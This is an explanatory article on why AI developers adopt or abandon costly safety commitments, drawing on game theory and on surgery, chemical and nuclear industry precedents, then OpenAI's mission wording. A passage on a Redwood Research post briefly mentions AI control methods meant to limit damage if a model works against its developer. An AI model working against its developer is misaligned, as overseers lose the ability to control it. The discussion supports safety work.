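# Adoption of costly safety commitments by AI developers and users

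## What a costly safety commitment is and what adopting one involves

A safety commitment in artificial intelligence (AI) is a stated promise to accept a restriction, check or expense in order to reduce the risks of an AI system. A company may promise to stop training a model if its safeguards fall short, to limit what the model will do for customers, or to let outsiders inspect its work. People and firms that use AI also make such commitments. An office may, for example, require an employee to approve every change to its files before an AI program makes it. Some commitments demand little, but others are costly because they take money, slow work or reduce sales. Whoever makes a costly commitment bears the full burden while competitors and the public share the benefit, which raises the question of whether such commitments can spread and last.

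The question matters most for frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research with contributions from more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if the trend continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A company that holds back such a model for a few months leaves that investment idle.

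### What a commitment costs, and when

The costs of a commitment fall at different times. The *switching cost* is the one-off expense, effort and loss of moving to a new way of working. A developer that agrees to let outside evaluators work inside the company has to vet them, set up secure accounts for them and settle what they may publish before they test anything. The *running cost* is the money, speed or usefulness a company gives up for as long as it keeps the commitment. When a firm has its staff approve every action of an AI agent (an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser), they lose some time every working day. The *exit cost* is what the company loses by abandoning the commitment later. A developer that withdraws a public promise to halt training may lose employees who joined because of the promise, and it may owe customers money if it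 wrote the promise into their contracts.

A high switching cost slows adoption, but a company that has paid it can't recover the money by abandoning the commitment, and may have to pay again to switch back. Running costs continue and can rise unexpectedly. For example, a month's delay costs more when a competitor has just released a better model. The exit cost gives a company a reason to keep its commitment. If it considers only money, it will do so as long as the future running costs, minus the benefits of the commitment, are less than the exit cost.

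Marketing researchers study switching costs to understand why customers stay with a supplier. They divide these costs into procedural ones (lost time and effort), financial ones (lost money or other quantifiable resources) and relational ones (the discomfort of losing an identity and breaking bonds). In *How procedural, financial and relational switching costs affect customer satisfaction, repurchase intentions*, Blut, Frennea and colleagues pooled 233 effects from more than 133,000 customers and found that relational costs had the strongest association with buying from the same supplier again. Customers' choices are very different from a laboratory's decisions about how to train a model, and an association does not prove a cause, but the three categories suggest which costs to look for when a developer adopts a safety commitment. A new safety procedure takes engineers' time and managers'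 money, and it may also require a team that prides itself on shipping quickly to think of itself differently, a cost that does not appear in a budget. After a few years, dropping the commitment may carry a relational cost of its own if the company has hired people who joined because of it.

### Signing, practising and keeping

Adopting a costly safety commitment involves signing it, putting it into practice, and then keeping it when doing so becomes more costly. These steps closely parallel Everett Rogers's 1962 theory of how new ideas and products spread, which El Malouf and Bahemia (2023) review in *Diffusion of Innovations*. In that theory, an adopter learns of an innovation, forms an opinion of it, decides whether to adopt it, puts it to use, and then looks for confirmation that the decision was right. Some adopters later drop the innovation because something better has come along or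 because it disappointed them, which the theory calls discontinuance. Adopters of a costly safety commitment may also drop it because keeping it has become more costly, regardless of how well it works.

Signing a safety commitment, practising it and keeping it each require different evidence. A signature proves only the first. To learn whether a company practises what it signed, an outsider needs records of which checks took place, who carried them out and what changed as a result. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, which proposes stricter rules of evidence for AI safety research, warns that well-meant compliance regimes can turn into box-ticking, where people follow the form of a practice after it has lost its substance. Nobody can observe whether a company keeps a commitment until doing so becomes expensive. For example, a company that makes a pause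 pledge, a promise to stop training or releasing models if safeguards fall short, gives up almost nothing while its safeguards look adequate.

### Why safety practices spread slowly

Rogers named five attributes that affect how fast an innovation spreads, depending on how potential adopters perceive them. Four speed up adoption: *relative advantage* (whether the innovation looks better than what it replaces), *compatibility* (how well it fits the adopters' values, experience and needs), *trialability* (how far they can try it on a small scale first) and *observability* (how visible its results are to others). The fifth, *complexity* (how hard the innovation seems to understand and use), slows adoption.

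One example is a rule that a developer must hold a safety review before each training run, with the power to stop the run. Its relative advantage looks poor to the people who want the model finished, because the review delays a valuable product and its reward, if it works, is that an accident doesn't happen. Preventive measures generally have this disadvantage. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, a paper on preventing addiction, Rogers (2002) observed that preventive innovations require action at one time to avoid an unwanted condition later, and attributed their slow spread partly to the delayed reward.

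The rule does better on compatibility, since companies already test models before release and an earlier check extends that practice. Complexity is an obstacle because reviewers have to judge a model that does not exist yet, and Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new one. Trialability is good because the company can try the rule on small training runs first. Observability is bad because developers keep much of what they know about their models private, and a competitor would rarely learn that a review had stopped anything. Two attributes therefore favour the rule and three count against it. These ratings are rough, and a developer that had just suffered a serious accident would probably see more advantage in the rule.

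Rogers's attributes describe the practice, but the organisation that has to carry it out also matters. *A theory of organizational readiness for change* (Weiner, 2009), written about health care, defines readiness as members' shared resolve to carry out a particular change and their shared belief that they can. People may commit themselves because they want the change, because they have to accept it, or because they feel they ought to, and Weiner considers wanting it the highest level of commitment. Their confidence depends on whether they think they know what the change will take, have the resources for it, and can carry it out in their current situation.

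When a developer is about to introduce the review, the safety team may want it, while the engineers who train the models go along because management has decided. In Weiner's account, this uneven resolve can cause trouble by itself, because the change needs both groups. Staff may know roughly what the review requires on paper but have little idea how to judge a borderline case. Resources are tight if the people best able to judge a model are also needed to build it. The situation can also change quickly, and a team that was confident in a quiet quarter may be less so in the week a competitor releases a stronger model.

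Weiner expects an organisation's readiness to vary from one change to another. A hospital, in his example, could be very ready for electronic medical records but unready for a new scheduling system. Where readiness is low, he predicts that staff will at best comply, and will use the new practice intermittently and unevenly. The theory has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. *Implementing the organizational readiness for change survey*, a study of a midwifery programme in Sierra Leone, used a 12-item questionnaire based on the theory and noted that more evidence is needed that its scores predict what organisations go on to do. Weiner also cautions that readiness does not make a change worthwhile. A company can faithfully carry out a poorly designed safety review for years and be no safer.

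Readiness concerns what happens inside one organisation, and Rogers's theory is limited in a similar way. El Malouf and Bahemia list among its limitations that it has no specific variables for collective adoption, such as critical mass or common standards. This is a serious gap for AI developers, because the cost of a commitment to one company depends heavily on what the others do.

### Two companies and one commitment

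An invented example shows the difficulty. Two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to adopt the same safety commitment. Each adoption costs the adopter 4 and makes a damaging accident less likely, which is worth 3 to each company. If both adopt, each gets 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. If only A adopts, A gets 3 − 4 = −1 and B gets 3. If neither adopts, both get 0.

Company A does better by holding back, whatever Company B does. If B adopts, A gets 3 by holding back and 2 by adopting. If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and −1 by adopting. B reasons the same way, so neither adopts and both get 0, although each would get 2 if both adopted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

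A penalty for not adopting can reverse the result. With a penalty of *p*, holding back yields 3 − *p* or 0 − *p*, while adopting still yields 2 or −1, so adopting is better in both cases when *p* is greater than 1. The penalty has to exceed only the difference between the full cost of 4 and the 3 that the adopter gains from its own care.

An exit cost can likewise keep a company that has already adopted from quitting. Suppose both companies have adopted and quitting would cost either of them 1.5. At a running cost of 4, a company would gain 1 from quitting, before the exit cost, so it stays. If competition raises the running cost to 5, it would gain 2, so it leaves. Both companies would still have 1 each if they stayed, compared with 0 each once both have left. An exit cost that was high enough at adoption can therefore become too low later, even if neither company's intentions have changed.

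Suppose instead that the accident becomes less likely only if both companies adopt, and that this reduction in risk is worth 6 to each. Each again gains 2 if both adopt, but a company that adopts alone loses 4.

| What the companies do | Each adopter's care is worth 3 to both | Only joint adoption helps, worth 6 to both |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | A: 2, B: 2 | A: 2, B: 2 |
| Only A adopts | A: −1, B: 3 | A: −4, B: 0 |
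| Neither adopts | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 0 |

When adoption helps only if both companies adopt, neither gains by leaving it to the other. If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and 0 by holding back. The risk for A is adopting alone, which gives it −4. If A thinks B will adopt with probability *q*, its expected payoff from adopting is 6*q* − 4, which is positive only when *q* is above two-thirds. With the same costs and benefits, a company would therefore adopt if it were 70% sure that its rival would, but not if it were only 60% sure.

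A conditional commitment binds a company only if others do the same, so under either assumption no company risks being the only one to adopt. The commitment is much more likely to hold when only joint adoption helps, because each company then wants to keep its word as long as it expects the other to. When each adopter's care helps both, a company gains 1 by signing and then secretly not taking that care, so inspection and a penalty are needed to enforce the commitment.

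Which assumption suits AI depends on where the danger comes from. If a single careless developer can cause the accident everyone fears, the other developers' care does little to prevent it, and the payoffs look like those in the right-hand column. This is also the core of the argument against pausing alone. If each developer's models carry separate risks, one company's care does some good by itself, and the left-hand column fits better. Both kinds of risk probably exist.

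The example is much simpler than a real market, but Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure. They write that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk, or delay a release for more testing, may lose market share to competitors that put speed first. They don't estimate how much. Much of the harm from AI falls on third parties, and it can be delayed, spread out and hard to trace, which further weakens a company's reasons to spend on preventing it. Governments face a similar choice between speed and safety when they treat AI as economically and strategically important. Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence that the safety measures leading developers have adopted voluntarily are effective in the long term.

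Navaie applies this reasoning to research. A laboratory that invites outsiders to try to refute its safety claims bears the burden alone if its competitors do not follow, which puts it at a first-mover disadvantage. In a pilot study, he checked ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave acceptably. Nine substantively discussed their own limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. One would expect this pattern in a prisoner's dilemma, since discussing limitations is less of a burden than submitting to outside checks. However, the sample is tiny and only one person coded it. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check extends to about 28%. A shortage of people able to do these checks could also explain the result.

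Navaie's proposed remedies would change the incentives. Conferences and journals could refuse safety papers that lack an independent check. Research funders could set aside 5 to 10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims, which would spread the expense. Regulators and large buyers could write the same demands into codes of practice and purchasing rules. Navaie concedes that a laboratory competing purely on capability would still be at a disadvantage.

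### Costly signals

When adoption depends on trust, a company needs a way to earn it. Economists and biologists look for a *costly signal*, an act that shows intent because someone without that intent would not find it worth doing. A statement of good intentions is not enough, because a company without good intentions can issue the same statement.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reputation for care is worth 5 to any developer, in customers and recruits. Opening its training records to inspectors costs a careful developer 2, mostly in staff time. It costs a careless one 8, because the inspectors will find problems that it then has to fix. The careful developer gains 3 by opening its records and the careless one would lose 3, so only the careful one does it, and an observer can tell them apart. If opening the records cost both developers 2, both would do it and the observer would learn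 nothing. If it cost both 8, neither would do it. An expensive act therefore signals care only if it costs a careless developer more than a careful one.

By this standard, signing a pledge reveals little about a company. What it does in practice reveals more, provided that outsiders can see it. Navaie suggests that an independent body could certify laboratories that follow his rules, to signal their credibility to outsiders. This works to the extent that careless laboratories find the certificate harder to get. Keeping a pledge when doing so is expensive is the most convincing evidence, but it comes too late for a rival that had to decide beforehand.

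### When a developer has a safety budget

People who press companies for safety measures often assume that a developer is willing to give up a fixed amount of usefulness, and ask how to get the most safety for it. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examines when that assumption is right. In the model, there are two ways to make a developer's AI safer. Researchers can find techniques that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or someone can get the developer to accept a larger loss. The loss can be measured in speed, and the post gives the hypothetical case of a safety measure that reduces usefulness as much as slowing down all of a developer's staff and computers by 20%.

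The post argues that a "rushed reasonable developer" has a real budget for safety. Such a company shares the beliefs and values of the person asking for safety but is constrained, perhaps because a rival is a year behind and it thinks letting the rival catch up would be a disaster. It will choose whichever measures remove the most risk for their cost. If extra capability is worth less to this developer the more it has, then making it more capable leads it to spend more on safety. Redwood Research thinks this effect is weaker in practice, since advances leak to competitors through products, new hires, conversation and hacking.

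A company that does not share those beliefs can still act as if it had a budget when it bargains directly with people who hold them. For example, valued employees who might resign can win concessions up to some total cost. Because they choose the concessions, they will ask for the measures they think most effective. They can also see whether the company follows through, because they work there.

When the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or staff who have not thought much about the subject, the developer does whatever satisfies them with the least burden to itself. A measure's chance of adoption then depends much less on its value for safety. It still depends on how much usefulness would be lost, but also on whether the measure is easy to explain, which groups happen to like it and whether outsiders can verify it. Redwood Research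 expects both kinds of situation to occur and considers it plausible that this one matters more. The post's argument is based on incentives, not data, so it cannot establish how often real developers are in either situation.

Public commitments mostly address outside audiences, and if the argument holds, a developer's willingness to make a large sacrifice for one of them is weak evidence that it would sacrifice as much for another. A review before each training run is easy to explain to a legislator. Developers might not adopt a subtler measure that removed more risk for the same sacrifice, because nobody with influence over them would know to ask for it. Redwood Research advises safety researchers to give more attention to techniques that still work when the company applying them is not very sincere. It favours AI control, a family of methods meant to limit the damage even if a model is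 working against its developer, partly because outsiders can evaluate such methods more reliably than they can evaluate a claim that the model is aligned.

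## How surgery, chemicals and nuclear power adopted costly safety practices

Hospitals, chemical manufacturers and nuclear power companies took up costly safety practices years before AI developers did, and researchers have since measured what happened to deaths, emissions and accidents. Many organisations in all three industries signed up, but the results differed widely.

### The surgical checklist

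In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidelines for safe surgery, and a team of doctors turned them into a 19-item checklist. The surgical team goes through the items aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, at least a nurse and an anaesthesia professional confirm the patient's identity, the operation site and any known allergy. Before the first incision, the whole team checks that everyone has been introduced by name and role, the surgeon reviews the critical steps and expected blood loss, and someone confirms that the patient has had any antibiotics needed. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that the needle, sponge and instrument counts are complete.

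The checklist itself costs almost nothing, but using it requires a pause in every operation. Part of the difficulty of adopting it is social, because a surgeon has to stop and listen while a nurse reads.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities including Seattle, London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced it with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

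The hospitals had a lot of help. Each had a local investigator to lead the project, managers who had agreed to support it and a full-time data collector. The researchers told each local leader where the hospital's care had fallen short in the first phase, then visited the site and supplied a training video. Each hospital started with one to four operating rooms. Even so, teams carried out all six tracked safety measures for only 56.7% of patients, up from 34.2%.

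Haynes and colleagues compared each hospital before and after it adopted the checklist, with no control group, so other changes over the same months could account for some of the improvement. The fall in deaths was clear only in the four hospitals in poorer countries, where the rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four in richer countries it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance, although complications fell significantly in both groups.

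Hospitals adopted surgical safety checklists without waiting for a larger trial. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) reports that Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks, and that almost 6,000 hospitals around the world came to use the checklist or expressed interest in it. Ontario's health ministry encouraged adoption by requiring hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a checklist. All 101 hospitals in the study had introduced one by September 2010, more than a third of them in April.

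For each hospital, Urbach and colleagues compared operations in two three-month periods, one ending three months before the hospital adopted the checklist and the other starting three months after. The first periods included 109,341 operations in total and the second 106,370. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 0.71% before the checklist and 0.65% after, and the complication rate was 3.86% before and 3.82% after. Neither change was statistically significant, and no single hospital had a significant change in its death rate.

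These results rule out anything like the halving of deaths in the eight-hospital study, but they are consistent with a modest benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points was real, there were about 64 fewer deaths in the 106,370 later operations. Most of Ontario's patients went home the same day, and a checklist can do little to improve survival among patients who were already very unlikely to die.

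The Ontario result is awkward because hospitals reported such high compliance. In the first half of 2013, almost all the large community hospitals reported 99% or 100%, and the lowest figure was 91.6%. At each hospital a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, decided whether the team had completed the checklist. The figures also date from well after the operations in the study. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health argued in an accompanying editorial that teams often did not truly use the checklist, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

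Leape's explanation is plausible. Teams in the eight-hospital study had trained data collectors and constant encouragement, yet they completed all six tracked measures for little more than half of patients, so near-perfect use across a whole province would be surprising. *Surgical checklists*, a paper on the human side of the practice, accepts that the checklist saves lives but finds that hospitals have sometimes carried it out poorly. A ticked form looks the same whether the team discussed the expected blood loss or kept working while a nurse read the checklist aloud. *Implementation of World Health Organization behaviorally anchored rating scale and checklist utilization* describes a scale that researchers therefore developed to rate how a team behaves during the checklist.

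Studies that link checklist use to patient outcomes are harder to interpret. *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist*, a survey of 172 health facilities in Ethiopia, found significantly lower mortality where staff used the checklist but no significant difference in wound infections. Having enough staff and equipment probably makes it easier both to use a checklist and to keep patients alive, so the checklist may account for only part of the difference in mortality.

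Another explanation for Ontario's results is that its hospitals never persuaded operating room staff to support the checklist. Urbach and colleagues note that only programmes with team training, or with a broader safety system around the checklist, had matched the original results. They also suggest that staff may perform a checklist less well when it is mandatory. Weiner similarly predicts that staff who are not ready for a change will at best comply with it. The *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* describe a South Carolina programme that applied this idea. Hospitals joined voluntarily, formed leadership teams of clinicians and executives, and worked through twelve parts intended to change how surgical teams behave.

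The Ontario data give this explanation only limited support. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 had used a special intervention or educational programme to introduce the checklist. Urbach and colleagues also reasoned that early adopters were probably keener, but found that they did no better than late adopters. The comparison was reasonable, but the date of adoption is a crude measure of enthusiasm, and an educational programme can be anything from months of coaching to an afternoon's talk.

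Results elsewhere are mixed even with training. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a British orthopaedic project that used a training video and teaching sessions. Deaths fell from 1.9% to 1.6% and complications from 8.5% to 7.6%, but both changes could have been due to chance. An American hospital programme with team training, monitoring and coaching cut infections after colorectal surgery from 24.1% to 11.5%, but had no significant effect on deaths or on infections after other kinds of surgery.

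The eight-hospital study may have overstated what the checklist can do. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes an earlier debate about whether the list or the change of culture around it produced the improvement, and Haynes and colleagues had expected the two to work together. Ontario's hospitals could adopt the list within weeks of a policy announcement, but a change of culture takes longer, and their compliance reports did not measure that change.

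### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole American chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash, who has studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, observes that such codes appear in industries that the public considers unsafe or unable to control themselves.

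The industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which its members ratified in October 1989. Every member had to adopt the programme, which had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

The codes specified what a company had to organise but set no level of performance. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to revoke the membership of persistent offenders, but at the time of the study it had never expelled a company for failing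 to meet the requirements. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law often restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

Many economists would expect such a programme to attract companies with something to hide and to let members relax after joining. Other scholars are more hopeful. They expect executives of lagging companies to be embarrassed in front of their peers, members to come to see pollution differently, and engineers to learn better methods from each other.

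King and Lenox tested these expectations on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, using the emissions that plants had to report to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each sector and year they then estimated how much a plant of size *s* would normally emit:

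expected emissions = α + β₁*s* + β₂*s*²

A plant that emitted more than expected received a positive score, and a company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by size. A company counted as improving if its score fell from one year to the next. This method keeps a large plant in a high-emission industry from getting a high score just because of what it makes.

Members were larger and better known than other chemical companies, and they polluted more for their size and sector. Their scores improved more slowly than those of non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant in a second analysis, which controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that analysis was weak because few companies joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme did not speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement down.

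The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept to their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted outside pressure onto non-members. They also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully.

A harder problem is that companies chose whether to join. If those with the most difficult clean-up joined to get help, their slow progress would be weak evidence about the programme's effect. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) therefore looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. Suppose local pressure over a plant in New Jersey leads Dow Chemical to join. Its Louisiana plant then enters the programme too, although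 nothing has changed in Louisiana. Using this approach, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year.

The exact figure is uncertain, partly because the method assumes that what a company learns at one plant does not make pollution cheaper to cut at another. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger on a smaller sample, found that membership increased air pollution relative to plant size by 7 to 9% in several versions of the analysis and had no clear effect in others. Neither paper found that membership reduced pollution on average.

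Membership did seem to reduce accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that it prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the figure at only 0.66, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A likely reason for the reduction is that members had a private motive to follow the safety codes that they lacked for the pollution code, since an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, whereas emissions mostly harm other people.

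Critics had long asked for outside checks, and in 2002 the association announced that it would require them. Independent auditors would visit each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. The first round was due by the end of 2007, and companies would need a new certificate every three years. According to a draft paper by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), the auditors certify that a company has a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but do not certify how much it emits.

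The finished study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Certification may have come too late to add much, since laws and regulations covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, according to the 2013 draft.

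### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's nuclear plants responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund. Every American nuclear station takes part.

INPO's inspection teams include people on loan from other plants. They write their findings bluntly and give each plant a confidential numerical grade. The chief executives of the operating companies meet several times a year and must attend the meeting on the evaluations. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence to both the private criticism and the attention from chief executives. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the journal that he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units and was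 less sure about two of its coal-fired ones.

Plants also face financial pressure. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says that insurance rates help hold plants to account, along with grades and industry pressure. Jack Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the government regulator, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also points to the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability. Under the act, operators in effect insure one another against a very large accident, so each has a financial reason to care how the others run their reactors.

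In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees gave the first in-depth account of the changes after Three Mile Island and judged self-regulation a surprising success. The title refers to the nuclear companies, because a serious accident at one plant would have endangered them all. Rees did not think peer pressure worked by itself. King and Lenox cite his description of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has twice given the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

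The evidence that INPO made plants safer is weaker than INPO's reputation suggests. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare with, a problem that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note for concentrated industries generally. Ellis's slides show that American reactors had a median capability factor, the share of potential output a reactor is able to produce, of about 91% from 2007 to 2014. That is high, but it measures reliability rather than safety, and the regulator was also overseeing the plants throughout that period. Wolak and Taylor, who compare how governments and companies manage risk in nuclear power and in finance, count INPO among several reasons for the nuclear industry's relative success. Even Jeff Place of INPO, in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), gives most of the credit for better performance to the power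 companies' staff.

### Why some practices took hold

Companies organise because an accident at one can harm them all, but this shared risk does not guarantee that they change their practices. Chemical companies also faced it after Bhopal. King and Lenox argue that these companies had a common reputation to protect, and that a trade association can protect a reputation by influencing public opinion instead of reducing pollution. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that one company's accident did more harm to others in the industry after a major crisis, but that this harm fell again once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. Members could thus gain some protection without improving their emissions any faster than other companies. Nuclear operators shared insurance as well as a reputation, and there were few enough of them for their chief executives to meet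 in one room and discuss the worst plant.

Inspection seems to work best when the inspector looks at the work itself. Ontario's coordinators recorded whether a checklist was complete, and Responsible Care's auditors looked for a management system. An INPO inspector who has run a reactor can watch operators in a control room and judge whether they know what they are doing. This is an inference from a few cases, since nobody has compared these forms of inspection directly, but it would explain why adding outside auditors did so little for the chemical industry.

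Penalties can also encourage organisations to hide problems. A hospital in Ontario that reported 80% compliance would have looked bad in public, and the easiest remedy was to report a higher number. INPO avoids some of this by having outsiders assign the grades and by keeping them private, which gives plant staff less reason to hide problems. Private grading would work poorly if plants could ignore their grades without consequence, but insurers and the regulator put pressure on those that do. Andrew King, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, concludes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigning organisations or on the threat of government regulation. When a White House commission considered an INPO for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, its co-chairman Bill Reilly told Claims Journal that any such body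 would supplement strong federal regulation.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few, and a disaster at one could bring public anger and new restrictions on all of them. These similarities make an AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) a natural suggestion, but nuclear power had advantages that AI lacks.

One is a mature technology. When INPO began, American companies had been running commercial reactors for about two decades, and an experienced operator could recognise a badly run plant. Nobody has comparable experience with a model more capable than any before it, so inspectors may rely on whatever a company can document, as the chemical industry's auditors did. The results would also be difficult to measure. Urbach and colleagues studied more than 215,000 operations and still could not determine whether the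 checklist saved a few lives. Unless things go very badly, a handful of AI developers, each releasing a few leading models a year, will not produce enough accidents for a similar study.

The nuclear industry also had a regulator that could close a plant. An American company needs no equivalent federal licence to train an AI model, so a peer group that found a dangerous laboratory could not call on an agency with the same authority to stop it.

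Competition may be the largest difference between nuclear power and AI. In INPO's early years, most electricity companies sold power at regulated prices in their own territories, so one company could help another run its reactor better, or lend it an experienced engineer, without losing customers or giving away anything valuable. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, and an inspector on loan from a rival could learn highly valuable information. Some AI companies have agreed to admit evaluators from independent organisations, who avoid that conflict but have not run a frontier laboratory themselves. Antitrust law often limited how chemical companies could punish a member that broke the rules, and it could also make AI developers wary of agreeing to punish one another.

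## Mission statements and whether their wording changes conduct

A mission statement is a short description of what an organisation is for. Adding a safety commitment to it probably costs a company less than making one anywhere else, because a sentence can be written or deleted at almost no expense. Scholars and journalists took notice when OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dropped the word "safely" from its mission. But there is little reason to expect one word to have much effect, since even the chemical industry's detailed codes did not speed up the fall in members' pollution.

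### How OpenAI's wording changed

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. American nonprofits describe their mission in a yearly tax return, and tax authorities can use the description to judge whether an organisation still deserves its tax exemption. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) collected OpenAI's descriptions for every year from 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*.

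| Tax year | What the filing contained or changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI wants to benefit "humanity as a whole", to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans openly |
| 2018 | Drops the sentence about sharing plans openly |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 | Adds "safely", so that the aim is AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
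| 2023 | No change |
| 2024 | Replaces everything with one sentence, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

The word "safely" therefore appeared for only two years, although every filing before 2024 mentioned safe AI somewhere. The 2024 filing also dropped the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which OpenAI had used to describe itself from 2016 to 2023.

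By then OpenAI needed a lot of money. Ebrahim's *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* recounts how it set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and took more than $13 billion from Microsoft by 2024. Late that year investors put in another $6.6 billion, which would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed on a restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of a new for-profit company, OpenAI Group, and Microsoft holds 27%. The tax return with the shorter mission came out a month later.

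Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, reads the new wording as a signal that OpenAI now puts profits ahead of product safety. He also cites a report by the news outlet Platformer that the company had disbanded its "mission alignment" team. He worries that a board is hard to hold accountable for safety when its mission doesn't mention it.

OpenAI says that its goal has stayed the same. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it rephrased the mission and planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines safety as enabling the good effects of AI by reducing the bad ones, and calls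 it "core to our mission". If AI can benefit humanity only when it is safe, the mission statement did not need the word "safely".

This defence is reasonable as a reading of the sentence. OpenAI had also used almost the same words in a public document in 2018, so the shorter mission wasn't new. But the definition of safety is so broad that it rules out very little. OpenAI also argues that releasing models step by step helps safety because the company and society learn from each one, so a quick release and a delayed one can both count as safe. Dropping the phrase about financial return supports Ebrahim's reading better than dropping "safely" does, because it accompanied a real change in what investors could own.

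OpenAI's conduct has not closely followed the wording of its mission statement. It added "safely" in the filing for 2022, the year it released ChatGPT, and it acknowledges that some people in the field saw that release as bad for safety. It had removed the word some time before September 2026, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety work. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the company described the pause as a real competitive disadvantage. The mission statements alone would have suggested more caution in 2022 than in 2026, though too much else changed in those four years to isolate the effect of one word.

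### The promise to stop competing

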